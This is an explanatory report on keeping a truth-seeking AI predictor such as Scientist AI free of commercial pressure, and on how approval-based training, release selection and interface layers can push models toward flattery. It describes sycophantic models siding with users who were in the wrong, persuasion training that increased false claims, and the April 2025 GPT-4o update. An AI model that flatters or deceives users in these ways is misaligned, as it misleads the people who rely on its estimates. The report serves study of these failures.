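# Organizational firewalls between a truth-seeking predictor and product engagement incentives

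## What is a truth-seeking predictor, and what is it to be protected from?

A truth-seeking predictor is an AI system trained only to report how probable a statement is given the evidence, regardless of how the answer affects the reader. One such design is Scientist AI, under development at LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit launched by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* as a tool for scientific research and as a guardrail, meaning a check that blocks another AI system's action when the predicted risk of harm is too high. Both uses require probability estimates that nobody has distorted. Many AI developers, however, earn their money from users who like the answers, which gives them reason to make any system they run more agreeable. Some researchers therefore look to ownership, written commitments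 and divisions of work to keep commercial pressure off the predictor.

Suppose a founder uploads a business plan and asks, "Will this succeed?" A chatbot built to satisfy users might call the idea promising, mention two risks and offer to help with the pitch. A predictor needs a statement that is either true or false, such as "This company will make a profit in its third year", and it returns a probability, such as 0.20. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, for which the predictor returns 0.05. The founder will probably enjoy the chatbot's reply more, and that reply may even be accurate. But it depends partly on how founders tend to react, whereas the predictor's number is determined by the evidence about the company.

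### From evidence to a probability

The number that a predictor aims at is what statisticians call the Bayesian posterior: the probability of a statement once all the available evidence has had its say. Bengio and colleagues describe the calculation in two steps. Every theory that could explain the evidence gets a weight, which is the product of its prior (simpler theories start higher) and its likelihood (how probable the evidence would be if the theory were true). Each theory then makes its own prediction about the question, and the answer is the average of those predictions, by weight. With D for the evidence, T for a theory and Y for the statement in question:

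P(T | D) ∝ P(D | T) × P(T)

P(Y | D) = Σ P(Y | T) × P(T | D), summed over all theories T

Suppose two theories about the founder's company are equally simple, so they start with equal weight. Under the first, customers need the product, and the chance of a profit in year three is 50%. Under the second, they are merely curious, and the chance is 10%. Few trial users renewed, which is three times as probable under the second theory. The weights become 25% and 75%, and the estimated chance of a profit is 0.25 × 0.50 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.20. Someone who wanted to please the founder could do so without making anything up, by presenting only the optimistic theory.

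No computer can list every theory, so in practice a neural network has to approximate the posterior, and the approximation can be inaccurate. The posterior itself can also be wrong if the data are thin. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) uses "honest" to describe a predictor that may be mistaken, but whose answers depend only on the prior, the data and the kind of model, and never on a preference about their effects.

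An outsider can check such numbers for calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. If about a fifth of the companies whose plans got 20% have made a profit after three years, the predictor is calibrated at that level. The test is useful but fairly weak, because a predictor that gave every plan the average success rate would pass it and tell the founder nothing about this plan. Bengio and colleagues raised a subtler problem in 2025. A system with carefully calibrated probabilities can still mislead if they measure how likely someone is to say X rather than how likely X is to be true.

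### Treating what people say as evidence

Ordinary language models begin by learning to continue human-written text. LawZero points out that their probabilities describe which words are likely to come next, not whether a claim is true. Human text contains plenty of encouragement for founders from friends, consultants and people with shares to sell. A model that continues text well will therefore produce encouragement in contexts where people usually give it, even before any company has rewarded it for doing so.

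Scientist AI addresses this in the training data, through a step LawZero calls contextualization. Bengio called it a "truthification pipeline" in a 2025 conference talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*. Direct measurements, the outputs of executed code and mathematical proofs are entered as facts. Nearly everything else is entered as a communication act, a record that a particular source said a particular thing at a particular time. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, gives the example that Ptolemy did write that the Sun revolves around the Earth, even though it doesn't. Commercial claims get the same treatment. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an outside description of the design, a claim that a product is safe is recorded only as a claim, and the predictor has to assess from all the evidence whether the product is safe.

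The system must therefore estimate whether the claim is true. For every record of the form "A said X", training makes the system consider "X is true" as one possible explanation, alongside others such as A's wish to raise money. Suppose the founder's plan includes the claim that the market will triple, and the predictor had put the chance of that at 30%. Founders make such claims almost regardless of whether they are true, say in 90% of cases where the claim is true and 80% of cases where it is false. The estimate then rises only to 33%. If the same claim came from an analyst with no stake, who makes it in 60% of true cases and 10% of false ones, the estimate would rise to 72%.

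This is why the design should remove flattery that a model would otherwise copy from human text. A compliment enters the data as something one person said to another, so the system learns to explain compliments rather than to give them. Bengio, in *Introducing LawZero*, compares the system to a psychologist, who "can study a sociopath without acting like one". Repeating a falsehood should also do little to make the predictor accept it. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that if pages calling the Earth flat flooded the internet, an ordinary model would drift towards the claim, whereas a model trained on contextualized data would mostly learn more about the people who make it. When a user writes "I believe my plan will work", the predictor receives a record of what the user believes. That record may still raise the predictor's estimate a little if confident founders do succeed more often, but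 any increase beyond that would be flattery.

How well this works in practice is unknown. Language models don't seem to separate facts from beliefs automatically. James Zou and Mirac Suzgun tested 24 of them on telling truth from what people believe to be true (Stanford, 2025). *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* (Dolan, 2025) reports that even advanced models often failed to acknowledge that a person can hold a false belief. Those were ordinary models, now a year old, so the result is better evidence of the problem than of the proposed solution. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues set out requirements for contextualization but no finished algorithm. They also assume that a system which has learned to assess "X is true" in mathematics and measured science will carry the skill over to subjects with few established facts, which seem to include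 a start-up's prospects. Where the evidence is weak, the design calls for an uncertain answer or none. In late November 2026, LawZero still described Scientist AI as something it was building.

### Where the pressure to please comes from

Models copy flattery during the imitation stage, but developers also reward it, mostly without meaning to. After imitation, they usually train a model on human feedback. People rate or compare its answers, and training makes the kinds of answer they favor more frequent, whether they favor an answer because it is correct or because it agrees with them.

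Companies also track engagement metrics, which measure how much people use or like a product, such as daily active users, return visits and thumbs-up ratings. They do this because use and income tend to go together, but these metrics don't measure whether an answer was true. In an A/B test, a company gives two versions of a product to different users and compares their behavior. If founders return more often to the version with more optimistic forecasts, that version has a good chance of becoming the product, even though nobody at the company decided that forecasts should be more optimistic.

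The result is usually called sycophancy, a model's tendency to say what the user wants to hear at the expense of accuracy. The *Preliminary Report* (2026) of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI traces it to people's preference for responses that agree with them, and adds that chatbots flatter users to prolong interactions. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Agree* discusses a dispute in which a litigant, Nippon, alleges that OpenAI intentionally programmed ChatGPT to keep users interacting so that the company could collect training data. Whether or not this is true, raters who prefer agreement would be enough to produce sycophancy. Still, the money at stake has grown quickly. The *Preliminary Report* puts the annualized revenues of leading AI companies at about $2 billion in 2023 and more than $70 billion in 2026.

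Contextualization does not protect against this pressure, because it governs what goes into the training data and the pressure can come later. Fornasiere and colleagues write that a language model that merely predicts text has no goals of its own, but "can easily be given goal-directedness", for instance by training on human feedback. Nothing suggests that a finished predictor would be an exception. Its developer could collect ratings from founders, notice that they prefer 0.35 to 0.20, and keep training the predictor until its estimates rose.

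The same could happen to a guardrail, with worse results. In a toy example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would yield at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would. The system then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause harm, and withholds the answer. Customers dislike refusals, at least when their purposes are innocent, so a company that tuned the system for customer satisfaction would have a reason to want the harm estimate to be lower.

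Scientist AI's specification forbids such tuning and requires consequence-invariant training, in which whatever happens after a candidate model gives its answers can't count for or against it. But a developer who controls the model and the computers can stop following this requirement. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the safety argument, limits that argument to the risk of the predictor developing hidden goals and excludes deliberate human misuse. The paper also leaves aside the possibility that somebody engineers the prior or the data collection to steer the outcome. So the mathematical argument, if its assumptions hold, addresses the risk that a predictor goes wrong under the specified training, but not the risk that its owner changes that training.

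### Three kinds of barrier

An organizational firewall is meant to restrain the predictor's owner. It is a rule or structure that stops one part of an organization, or its funders, from influencing the work of another part. The term covers arrangements that work quite differently, and for a predictor it helps to distinguish three of them.

Ownership determines who appoints the leadership and who receives any profit. Bengio set up LawZero as a nonprofit "to prioritize safety over commercial imperatives", and a nonprofit has no shareholders who can demand a return. But a nonprofit still has funders, and it may own a company that sells things.

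A charter is a written statement of the organization's purpose and what it promises to do or not do. It can bind a company as well as a nonprofit. Its strength depends on who can amend it and whether anyone outside the leadership can object when the leadership ignores it.

Separation of the research model from the product concerns whether, in daily work, the predictor shares training data, staff, targets or release decisions with a consumer service. If founders' ratings never reach the team that trains the predictor, that team cannot train on them, even if the owners want it to. Of the three barriers, this one affects training most directly. It also appears to be the easiest to undo quietly, since a manager can merge two teams or share a dataset without changing the owners or the charter.

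An organization can have any of these without the others. A nonprofit could train its predictor on user ratings. A company with shareholders could wall off a small research group and leave it alone for years. An organization whose charter promises truthfulness could let a product team choose each new version by how often users return. Nonprofit status alone is therefore weak evidence of whether the founder with the business plan will get 0.20 or a more flattering estimate. To judge that, we need to know whether such barriers, alone or together, keep a predictor honest while they are in force, and how long comparable barriers have lasted at the organizations that adopted them.

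## How can product pressure reach a predictor?

Commercial pressure can change a predictor's answers by five routes: the reward in training, the choice of which version to release, the data and starting assumptions, the targets a company sets for its staff, and the software between the predictor and the user. Only the reward route involves training the predictor to please people. A firewall that blocks one route can leave the other four open, and any of those could change the founder's 0.20 to a more welcome number.

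### A reward for approval

After the imitation stage of training, the score given to a model's answers usually combines several aims. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company considers whether ChatGPT's answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them.

Suppose a developer scores a predictor in the same way. Let p be the true probability of a profit and q the number that the predictor reports. The score contains a penalty for inaccuracy and a bonus for approval, which rises with q because founders prefer higher numbers:

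reward = −(q − p)² + λq

Here λ is the weight on approval. The reward is highest where its slope is zero, so −2(q − p) + λ = 0, and the best report is

q = p + λ/2

With p = 0.2 and λ = 0.4, the best report is 0.4, which scores 0.12, while the honest report of 0.2 scores 0.08. This example uses a λ that makes the arithmetic easy. A real developer never sees p and would score reports against what happened (1 for a profit, 0 for none), but the report with the highest average score would be the same.

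Any weight on approval, however small, does some harm. The penalty grows with the square of the error, while the bonus grows in proportion to the error, so the bonus outweighs the penalty close to the honest answer. Raising the estimate by 0.01 from the honest answer adds 0.0001 to the penalty and 0.004 to the bonus. A smaller λ does less damage, and at λ = 0.04 the founder gets an estimate of 0.22.

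In this example, every estimate rises by the same amount, capped at 1, so most plans keep the same ranking. A test of whether better plans get higher estimates would probably miss the problem, but a calibration test would detect it because only about 20% of the plans rated at 40% would succeed.

Real approval probably depends more on what the user already believes. If the bonus is replaced with a penalty for disagreeing with the user, −λ(q − u)², where u is the user's own estimate, the best report becomes (p + λu)/(1 + λ). With λ = 0.5, a founder who expects a 35% chance hears 25%, while a founder with an equally good plan who expects 5% hears 15%. The average is still 20%, so checking the average would not reveal the problem. This version is also closer to research on human ratings. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis of Anthropic's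 preference data in which matching a user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred.

Training on ratings does not always have this effect. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that sycophancy increases when flattering answers are overrepresented among the highest-scoring answers. Raters who punished flattery would make the model less sycophantic. A developer might also measure approval over a longer period. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. This could discourage flattery, since a founder whose company has failed may well resent having been told 40%. But that rating arrives three years late, and it still measures satisfaction rather than accuracy.

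### Choosing the version that users like best

A company can get a more agreeable predictor without any approval bonus. Training involves chance, so ten runs of the same honest procedure produce ten slightly different predictors, some a little more generous to founders. If the company releases the version that users like best, it will tend to release a generous one.

The size of the effect depends on how many versions there are and how closely approval follows agreeableness. If approval follows a bell curve, the best-liked of ten versions is on average 1.54 standard deviations (a measure of the typical spread among versions) above the mean in approval. If the correlation between approval and agreeableness is only 0.3, that version is on average 0.3 × 1.54 = 0.46 standard deviations more agreeable than a typical one. If the company then builds each new set of ten versions around the last winner,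 with the same spread and selection method, agreeableness shifts by about 2.3 standard deviations after five releases.

This is also an illustration, and the effect on the estimate the founder sees depends on how much the versions differ. If they typically differ by one percentage point, five releases raise the estimate from 0.20 to about 0.22. If they differ by five points, it reaches about 0.32. Accurate training therefore gives some protection, because users have little to choose between when every version is close to the posterior.

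*A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises the worry that such tests could favor models that bring users back over models that help them. It also gives a good reason to doubt this, which is that an A/B test yields only one bit of information per proposed update, showing which version won. According to the post, such tests probably haven't shaped models much so far. On the assumptions above, a choice between two versions shifts agreeableness by only about 0.17 standard deviations, so a company would need about 14 of these choices to match the five rounds of ten. How soon it would make that many depends on how often it updates its product.

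Some teams consider far more than two candidates. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes how developers sampled checkpoints, or saved copies of a model in training, every 100 steps. They scored each on 19 examples, sometimes looked at every tenth step around a promising one, and used harder tests as fewer candidates remained. They also ran A/B experiments with users. People who accept or reject a code edit can often see whether it works, so their reactions are probably a better guide to quality than a founder's reaction to a forecast. OpenAI describes a similar last stage for ChatGPT, in which a small group of users tries a candidate and the company looks at thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns.

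Inspecting a predictor's training code would not reveal this route, because the company selects for approval after training, when it decides what to release.

### Data and starting assumptions

The developer also decides what evidence the predictor sees and how much weight each theory starts with. The founder's 0.20 came from two theories with equal starting weights and the evidence that few trial users renewed. If the developer leaves out the renewal records, the estimate is 0.30. If the developer keeps them but gives the optimistic theory a starting weight of 80%, it is 0.33. In both cases the predictor calculates the posterior correctly and reports what it calculates, but the posterior itself is biased.

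Product pressure can bias a predictor's data without anyone intending it. For example, a company might collect its data on start-ups from its own customers, who stop sending data when they go bankrupt. Success would then look more common than it is. Bengio and colleagues consider the deliberate case, in which someone selects data so that the predictor's answers cause a particular effect. They think this would be difficult to do and very unlikely to happen by accident. That seems right for a complicated harmful plan, but much less so for a general bias toward optimism.

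A developer who built a predictor on an existing chatbot model could also import that model's flattery along with its knowledge. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) concludes that sycophancy arises mainly before any training on human preferences, in pretraining, where a model learns to continue text, and in supervised fine-tuning, where it imitates sample answers. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) likewise found it before post-training in most of the model families it measured, and later stages raised or lowered it. However, *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* mentions an early finding of sycophancy in pretrained models that did not hold for OpenAI's models. Scientist AI's specification rules out starting from a pretrained language model except in experiments, but an owner short of money would have a reason to keep using a predictor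 built that way.

### Targets for staff

Most decisions about a product are too small for a charter to mention, and staff make them with their targets in mind. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how OpenAI came to set usage targets. When the product team began to track usage in early 2023, colleagues asked why it mattered whether people used the product. By October 2025, a memo to staff included the goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that in December the chief executive told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". ChatGPT missed the company's target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User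 and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

Senior managers don't always agree with such targets, or even know about them. In 2026 a leaked memo showed that a Microsoft vice president wanted to "make people addicted" to Scout, a new AI assistant. After the leak, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called this "absolutely a non goal", as quoted by Battelle (2026) in *Should AI Be Addictive?*. Simons (2026), in *Microsoft literally wants to 'make people addicted' to AI*, found the company's public denial hard to reconcile with the memo.

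None of these targets concerned a predictor. To see how such a target might affect one, suppose half of a predictor's estimates are five points too high and half are five points too low. Founders complain about the low estimates, and a team that wants them to return investigates the complaints and corrects only those estimates. Each correction makes the predictor more accurate, but the average estimate, which used to be right, ends up 2.5 points too high.

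People can also meet a target without serving its purpose. Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Less Is More*, studied a medical-device company that required about 5,000 employees to send at least 200 queries a month to an AI assistant. The counts bunched at the threshold, and 31% of the queries were repeated or off-task. When the company halved the requirement, query volume fell by 30%, and repeated or off-task queries made up about 90% of the drop. These employees used AI rather than building it, so the study is only indirect evidence about developers. It does suggest that a team with a target for return visits will find ways to increase them, which could include changing the predictor's estimates.

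### The layer between the predictor and the user

A founder would normally reach the predictor through an app, and the app's designers can make an honest answer misleading without changing the predictor. The simplest way is to reword the answer. If the predictor gives a startup a one-in-five chance of success, the app could tell the founder, "One in five companies like yours makes it, and you have what it takes." The number is still right, but the added praise suggests that the founder's chances are better than that.

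A company might train a second model to deliver estimates kindly. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) gives some reason for caution. Training for warmth raised the rate of wrong answers by about 7.6 percentage points on the original questions, and by about 11 points when the user stated a belief. Those models answered the questions themselves, so a model that only rephrases a fixed number might do better.

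Filtering is harder to detect than rewording. Suppose the app hides every estimate below 30%. The remaining estimates are as well calibrated as before, so a calibration test on what users saw would not reveal the filtering. Our founder would see no number and might take that as neutral news. The designers could also change the question, for example by showing a 60% chance that the company will have some revenue in year three instead of the chance of a profit.

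Some questions have more than one correct answer because publishing a prediction can change the outcome. If investors follow the predictor, a published probability of 0.10 might scare them away and prove correct, while 0.35 might attract enough money to prove correct as well. Bengio and colleagues leave this choice to the scaffold, their name for the code around the predictor, and require that it follow explicit, audited criteria, such as a preference for the safer answer. Without that rule, a company could always publish the more pleasing of the correct answers.

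Changes to this layer are also quick. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* reports that settings in the user's software can change the outcome of suggestions without any change to the model. In April 2025, OpenAI tried to make a GPT-4o update less flattering by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany each conversation, before it withdrew the model.

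### What consequence-invariant training requires

Bengio and colleagues set out the fullest attempt to close these routes by specification in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (July 2026). Their central requirement is consequence-invariant training. Nothing in the training objective, the updates or the choice of checkpoint may reward, penalize, rank or select a predictor because of what its answers bring about, whether those effects are real, predicted or merely desired. For a developer this comes down to four rules:

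- Train on a fixed dataset, and add nothing to it during the run that results from the predictor's own answers.
- Choose checkpoints only by metrics computed from that dataset.
- Never let the outcomes of deployment decide which future predictors survive.
- Build the prior and the dataset neutrally. The prior should be broad, for instance one that favors simpler theories, and nobody should pick records for the effect that the resulting answers will have.

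Besides forbidding flattery, these rules bar a developer from choosing the checkpoint whose forecasts proved most accurate after release, because forecasts can make themselves true. If a checkpoint gives a company a 5% chance of survival and investors leave as a result, the company fails and the forecast looks accurate. Selecting on such results would favor predictors whose forecasts help bring about the outcomes they predict.

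The developer may still add later outcomes and user reactions to a new, larger dataset for a later training run, as observations to explain. Suppose 70% of founders gave a thumbs-down to estimates below 25%. The next predictor can learn this and answer correctly when someone asks how founders react to bad news. Training doesn't reward it for giving founders better news, because the thumbs-down is a fact about founders and not part of its score. If the companies' accounts are also added to the dataset, they may raise or lower later estimates, and this is a proper way for a predictor to improve.

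The paper also states the requirement formally. Training is consequence-invariant if it proceeds the same way when we swap the labels, throughout, of futures that are equally probable under the prior given the same past. An objective fails this test if it prefers one of two equally accurate predictors because that predictor leads to a better-liked future, since the swap would make it prefer the other predictor.

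One of the paper's examples is a number that moves up or down one step at a time, partly in response to the published forecast. A consequence-invariant predictor cannot steer this number to 5 from both sides, because it would have to pull just as hard toward −5. It could steer the number to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image, so the protection is incomplete. The paper also leaves open exactly how the formal property relates to the plain-language version of the ban.

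### The safety bound and what approval does to it

The safety argument concerns predictors that are dangerous in a specific sense. The designers name a harmful event, and a predictor is dangerous if its use behind the guardrail raises the odds of that event, compared with giving no answers, by more than a set threshold. The main theorem limits how likely training is to produce one:

dangerous share ≤ C_bad × R_shell

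The paper groups possible predictors into bands by training loss, a measure of how far their answers are from the posterior overall. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the networks are still random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. As an invented example, if R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, at most one training run in a million would yield a dangerous predictor. The paper says that neither quantity can be computed directly in practice.

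Their argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm requires many errors that fit together. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 conversational turns with each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and they offer the figure only to give a sense of scale.

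Their case for a small C_bad rests on consequence-invariance. Training receives no signal that points toward the dangerous predictors, so it could favor them only by accident. Selecting guardrails by customer approval provides such a signal. Because customers dislike refusals, a company that releases the guardrail they like best favors low harm estimates on many questions at once. This gives the 10,000 errors a common cause, so they no longer have to coincide by chance.

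The earlier selection example illustrates the size of this effect. Suppose the dangerous versions are those more than three standard deviations more agreeable than the original average. At first they make up about one version in 740. In a batch centered 2.3 standard deviations higher, they make up about one in four, roughly 180 times as many. The theorem still holds, since it applies to any value of C_bad, but nobody has a reason to think that value is small.

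The paper also has a fallback argument that doesn't rely on C_bad. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior, so if a guardrail based on the exact posterior would be safe, the real one becomes safe too. An approval bonus also defeats this argument, because training then moves the predictor toward p + λ/2 instead of p. Selection among honestly trained versions is less of a threat here because they all converge on the same answers. How close a real system would get to the posterior is an open question.

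### Conditions that depend on the owner

Each condition of the argument depends on something the owner does, which no proof can enforce.

| Condition | What the mathematics supports | What the owner has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The posterior is the only best score | Better optimization brings answers closer to the posterior | Add no approval bonus, now or later |
| Fixed-data metrics decide between checkpoints | Training has no direct signal that favors dangerous versions | Ignore A/B results and usage figures when choosing a release |
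| Prior and data are neutral | The posterior has no preference among futures that the prior treats alike | Collect records without regard to whom the answers will please |
| User reactions enter later datasets only as observations | The current posterior depends only on evidence already fixed | Keep ratings out of the next version's score |
| The scaffold follows explicit, audited criteria | The theorem covers one defined guardrail rule | Apply no unwritten criteria, and let someone check |

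The table omits staff targets because the paper has no condition for them. Its ban on consequence-dependent training covers algorithmic signals, and a target is an instruction to people. If five managers look at return rates and agree on the version they prefer, they defeat the purpose of the ban without changing any code. The predictor's answers may not reveal this. Bengio and colleagues concede that consequence-invariance is difficult to test or certify from a system's outward behavior, so an auditor would need to examine how the organization works as well as the predictor's answers.

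The argument also doesn't cover everything a company would be likely to sell. It leaves out misuse and the safety of agents (systems that act on their own) built on top of the predictor. An assistant that used the founder's 0.20 to decide which investors to email would need its own safety case. If the company then trained the predictor on the results of those emails, the paper's argument would no longer apply to the predictor either.

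## What happens when user approval guides training and release?

When developers train a chatbot on users' approval, or release the version that users like best, it usually becomes more agreeable. The evidence that it also becomes less truthful is more mixed. Researchers have tested this on ordinary language models, not on a predictor, and mostly in conversations where there is no probability to check. In the best-documented real case, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, in April 2025 and withdrew the update within days.

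### People prefer the flattering answer

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 11 leading models for advice and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. Some of the requests came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In 2,000 cases where the forum had decided that the poster had behaved badly, the models still sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

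The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either backed them or disagreed. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Those who got the flattering chatbot rated themselves 25% more "in the right", about one point on a seven-point scale, and were 10% less willing to make amends. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of participants who had met with disagreement apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had met with agreement.

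The flattered participants also rated the adviser's replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted it more, and said they were more likely to come back (by 13% in the live chat). A company that compared the two chatbots on ratings or return visits would therefore choose the one that left people with a worse view of their own conflict.

The flattering replies swayed people's judgment just as much without a warm, human tone, so a predictor's dry style would not protect its users. In the experiment that measured perceived objectivity, flattery had a stronger effect on participants who thought the adviser was objective. People would presumably see a system that outputs probabilities as objective, so a founder might take a flattering probability of 0.35 more seriously than a chatbot's compliments.

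All the participants were in the United States, and the study measured whether they intended to return, not whether they did. Cheng and colleagues also compared approving replies only with disapproving ones, because people often read attempts at neutral replies as mild approval. Some of the measured gap may therefore come from participants' dislike of being told they were wrong.

### Training on what an audience chooses

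Competing for an audience can also lead a model to produce more false claims. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning messages. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. A separate model checked the messages for false claims.

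The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but those two figures come from different training methods, and the figures for elections come from different models. For text feedback alone, the matched results are:

| Model and task | Contests won against the untrained model | Misleading messages before training | Misleading messages after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
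| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases, even though the researchers had instructed the models to stay truthful. In one example, a trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. Most of the increases were small in absolute terms, and more misleading messages did not always accompany more wins. Llama's social media posts became more accurate while winning more often, and Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading with almost no gain in sales.

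The simulated customers had only the pitches to judge by, so they could not favor the accurate one, however much they valued accuracy. A founder who rates a three-year forecast on the day it arrives is in much the same position, because the outcome isn't known yet.

Simulated audiences are also a weak stand-in for people. In *PRISM-X* (2026), human users and chatbots made each other more sycophantic from one turn to the next, but when a simulated user became more sycophantic, the chatbot became less so. El and Zou checked one of their results on people, who chose the trained Llama's pitch over the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). This confirms the gain in persuasion for one model and task, but the rest of the study depends on simulation.

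Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, ran a comparable experiment on real users of Meta's chatbot. Users can attach a heart to a reply, and do so for about one reply in a thousand. The researchers trained a separate reward model to estimate how likely a reply is to get a heart, and added its score to the scores for helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (weighted 0.3). The heart score was weighted 0 in the first version, 0.1 in the second and 0.3 in the third, and each version then answered at least a million prompts.

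Hearts rose by 9.7% in the second version and by 28% in the third, from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 replies. The helpfulness score fell by 4% and 16%, respectively. The chatbot became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. It also said goodbye more often, because people tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation. The word "bye" appeared in 0.7% of replies in the first version and 2.8% in the third. In one case, the third version kept saying goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish.

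Han and colleagues noticed that their reward model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones and sometimes gave low scores to correct refusals, though they did not measure sycophancy itself. They concluded that the model was probably useful only for tone. Their reward is similar to the approval bonus in the founder example, with a real company choosing the weight, and it would contain almost no information about which estimate was right.

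In the same paper, the researchers used their reward model to score ten earlier models on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. The scores correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts when real users tried those models. The researchers suggested using the score to screen releases, together with checks on factuality, helpfulness and safety. A company with such a tool can rank hundreds of candidates by expected approval before any user sees them. This weakens one reason for thinking that release selection is slow, which is that an A/B test only shows which of two versions won.

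### How much of the flattery comes from approval

Researchers have long blamed human feedback for sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in five AI assistants and showed that people and reward models often prefer a well-written flattering answer. Newer measurements suggest that this preference is fairly weak and that much of the flattery has other causes.

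Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three public collections of human choices between answers. In Anthropic's collection, people chose the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. In a collection with raters from five countries, the gap was only 1.5 points. Part of the preference was harmless, since people favored agreement with true claims.

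The collections differed most when a user made an invalid moral claim. In those cases, people on Chatbot Arena, an open website for comparing models, favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while the raters from five countries slightly favored the less agreeable one. A developer who chooses raters and instructions carefully may therefore be able to collect feedback that doesn't reward flattery. Developers can't make those choices when the feedback comes from ordinary customers clicking thumbs up or down.

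AI judges can also introduce some flattery, even when a company collects no user feedback. Developers sometimes have a model grade answers against written criteria. The Meta team looked for values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that might lead a judge to reward agreement. They trained a small Llama model with criteria that stressed those values and, separately, with criteria that played them down. After 1,000 steps, the model trained to the first set agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often. The team had picked the values for this effect, and randomly chosen values sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

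*Don't Blame The Preferences* tested three small open models after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning on sample answers, each model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. This is good evidence against blaming raters for most of the flattery in these models. However, larger commercial models that had gone through preference training themselves wrote a sizable part of the sample answers, so raters' approval may have influenced the small models indirectly.

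*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* reports that deferring to a claim in the prompt and giving way to a user's objection have different origins. Base models, which have only learned to continue text, already defer to a claim in the prompt, and they defer more to a professor than to an unreliable source. But they largely keep their answer when a user only objects, for example with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every model that had gone through later training gave way to that objection more often than its base model did.

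If the same holds for predictors, the founder's confident business plan could push an estimate up even without any training on approval. LawZero's contextualized data should remove this habit. Backing down when a user asks "Are you sure?" seems to come from later training stages that Scientist AI's design leaves out, though an owner could still add them. The experiment can't isolate the effect of approval, because those stages also include imitation of sample answers.

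### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI published two accounts of its update, a short one within days and a longer one on 2 May. The update combined several changes, including ones to user feedback, memory and data freshness. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI wrote that each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but its early assessment was that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

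When OpenAI reviewed the candidate, its automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used for release decisions tracked sycophancy, even though its published rules for model behavior discourage it. A small group of users tried the model in an A/B test and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update on the testers' impressions alone, and it launched the update because of the positive signals from users.

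The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong, and that night staff changed the system prompt as a stopgap. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. In its first account, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

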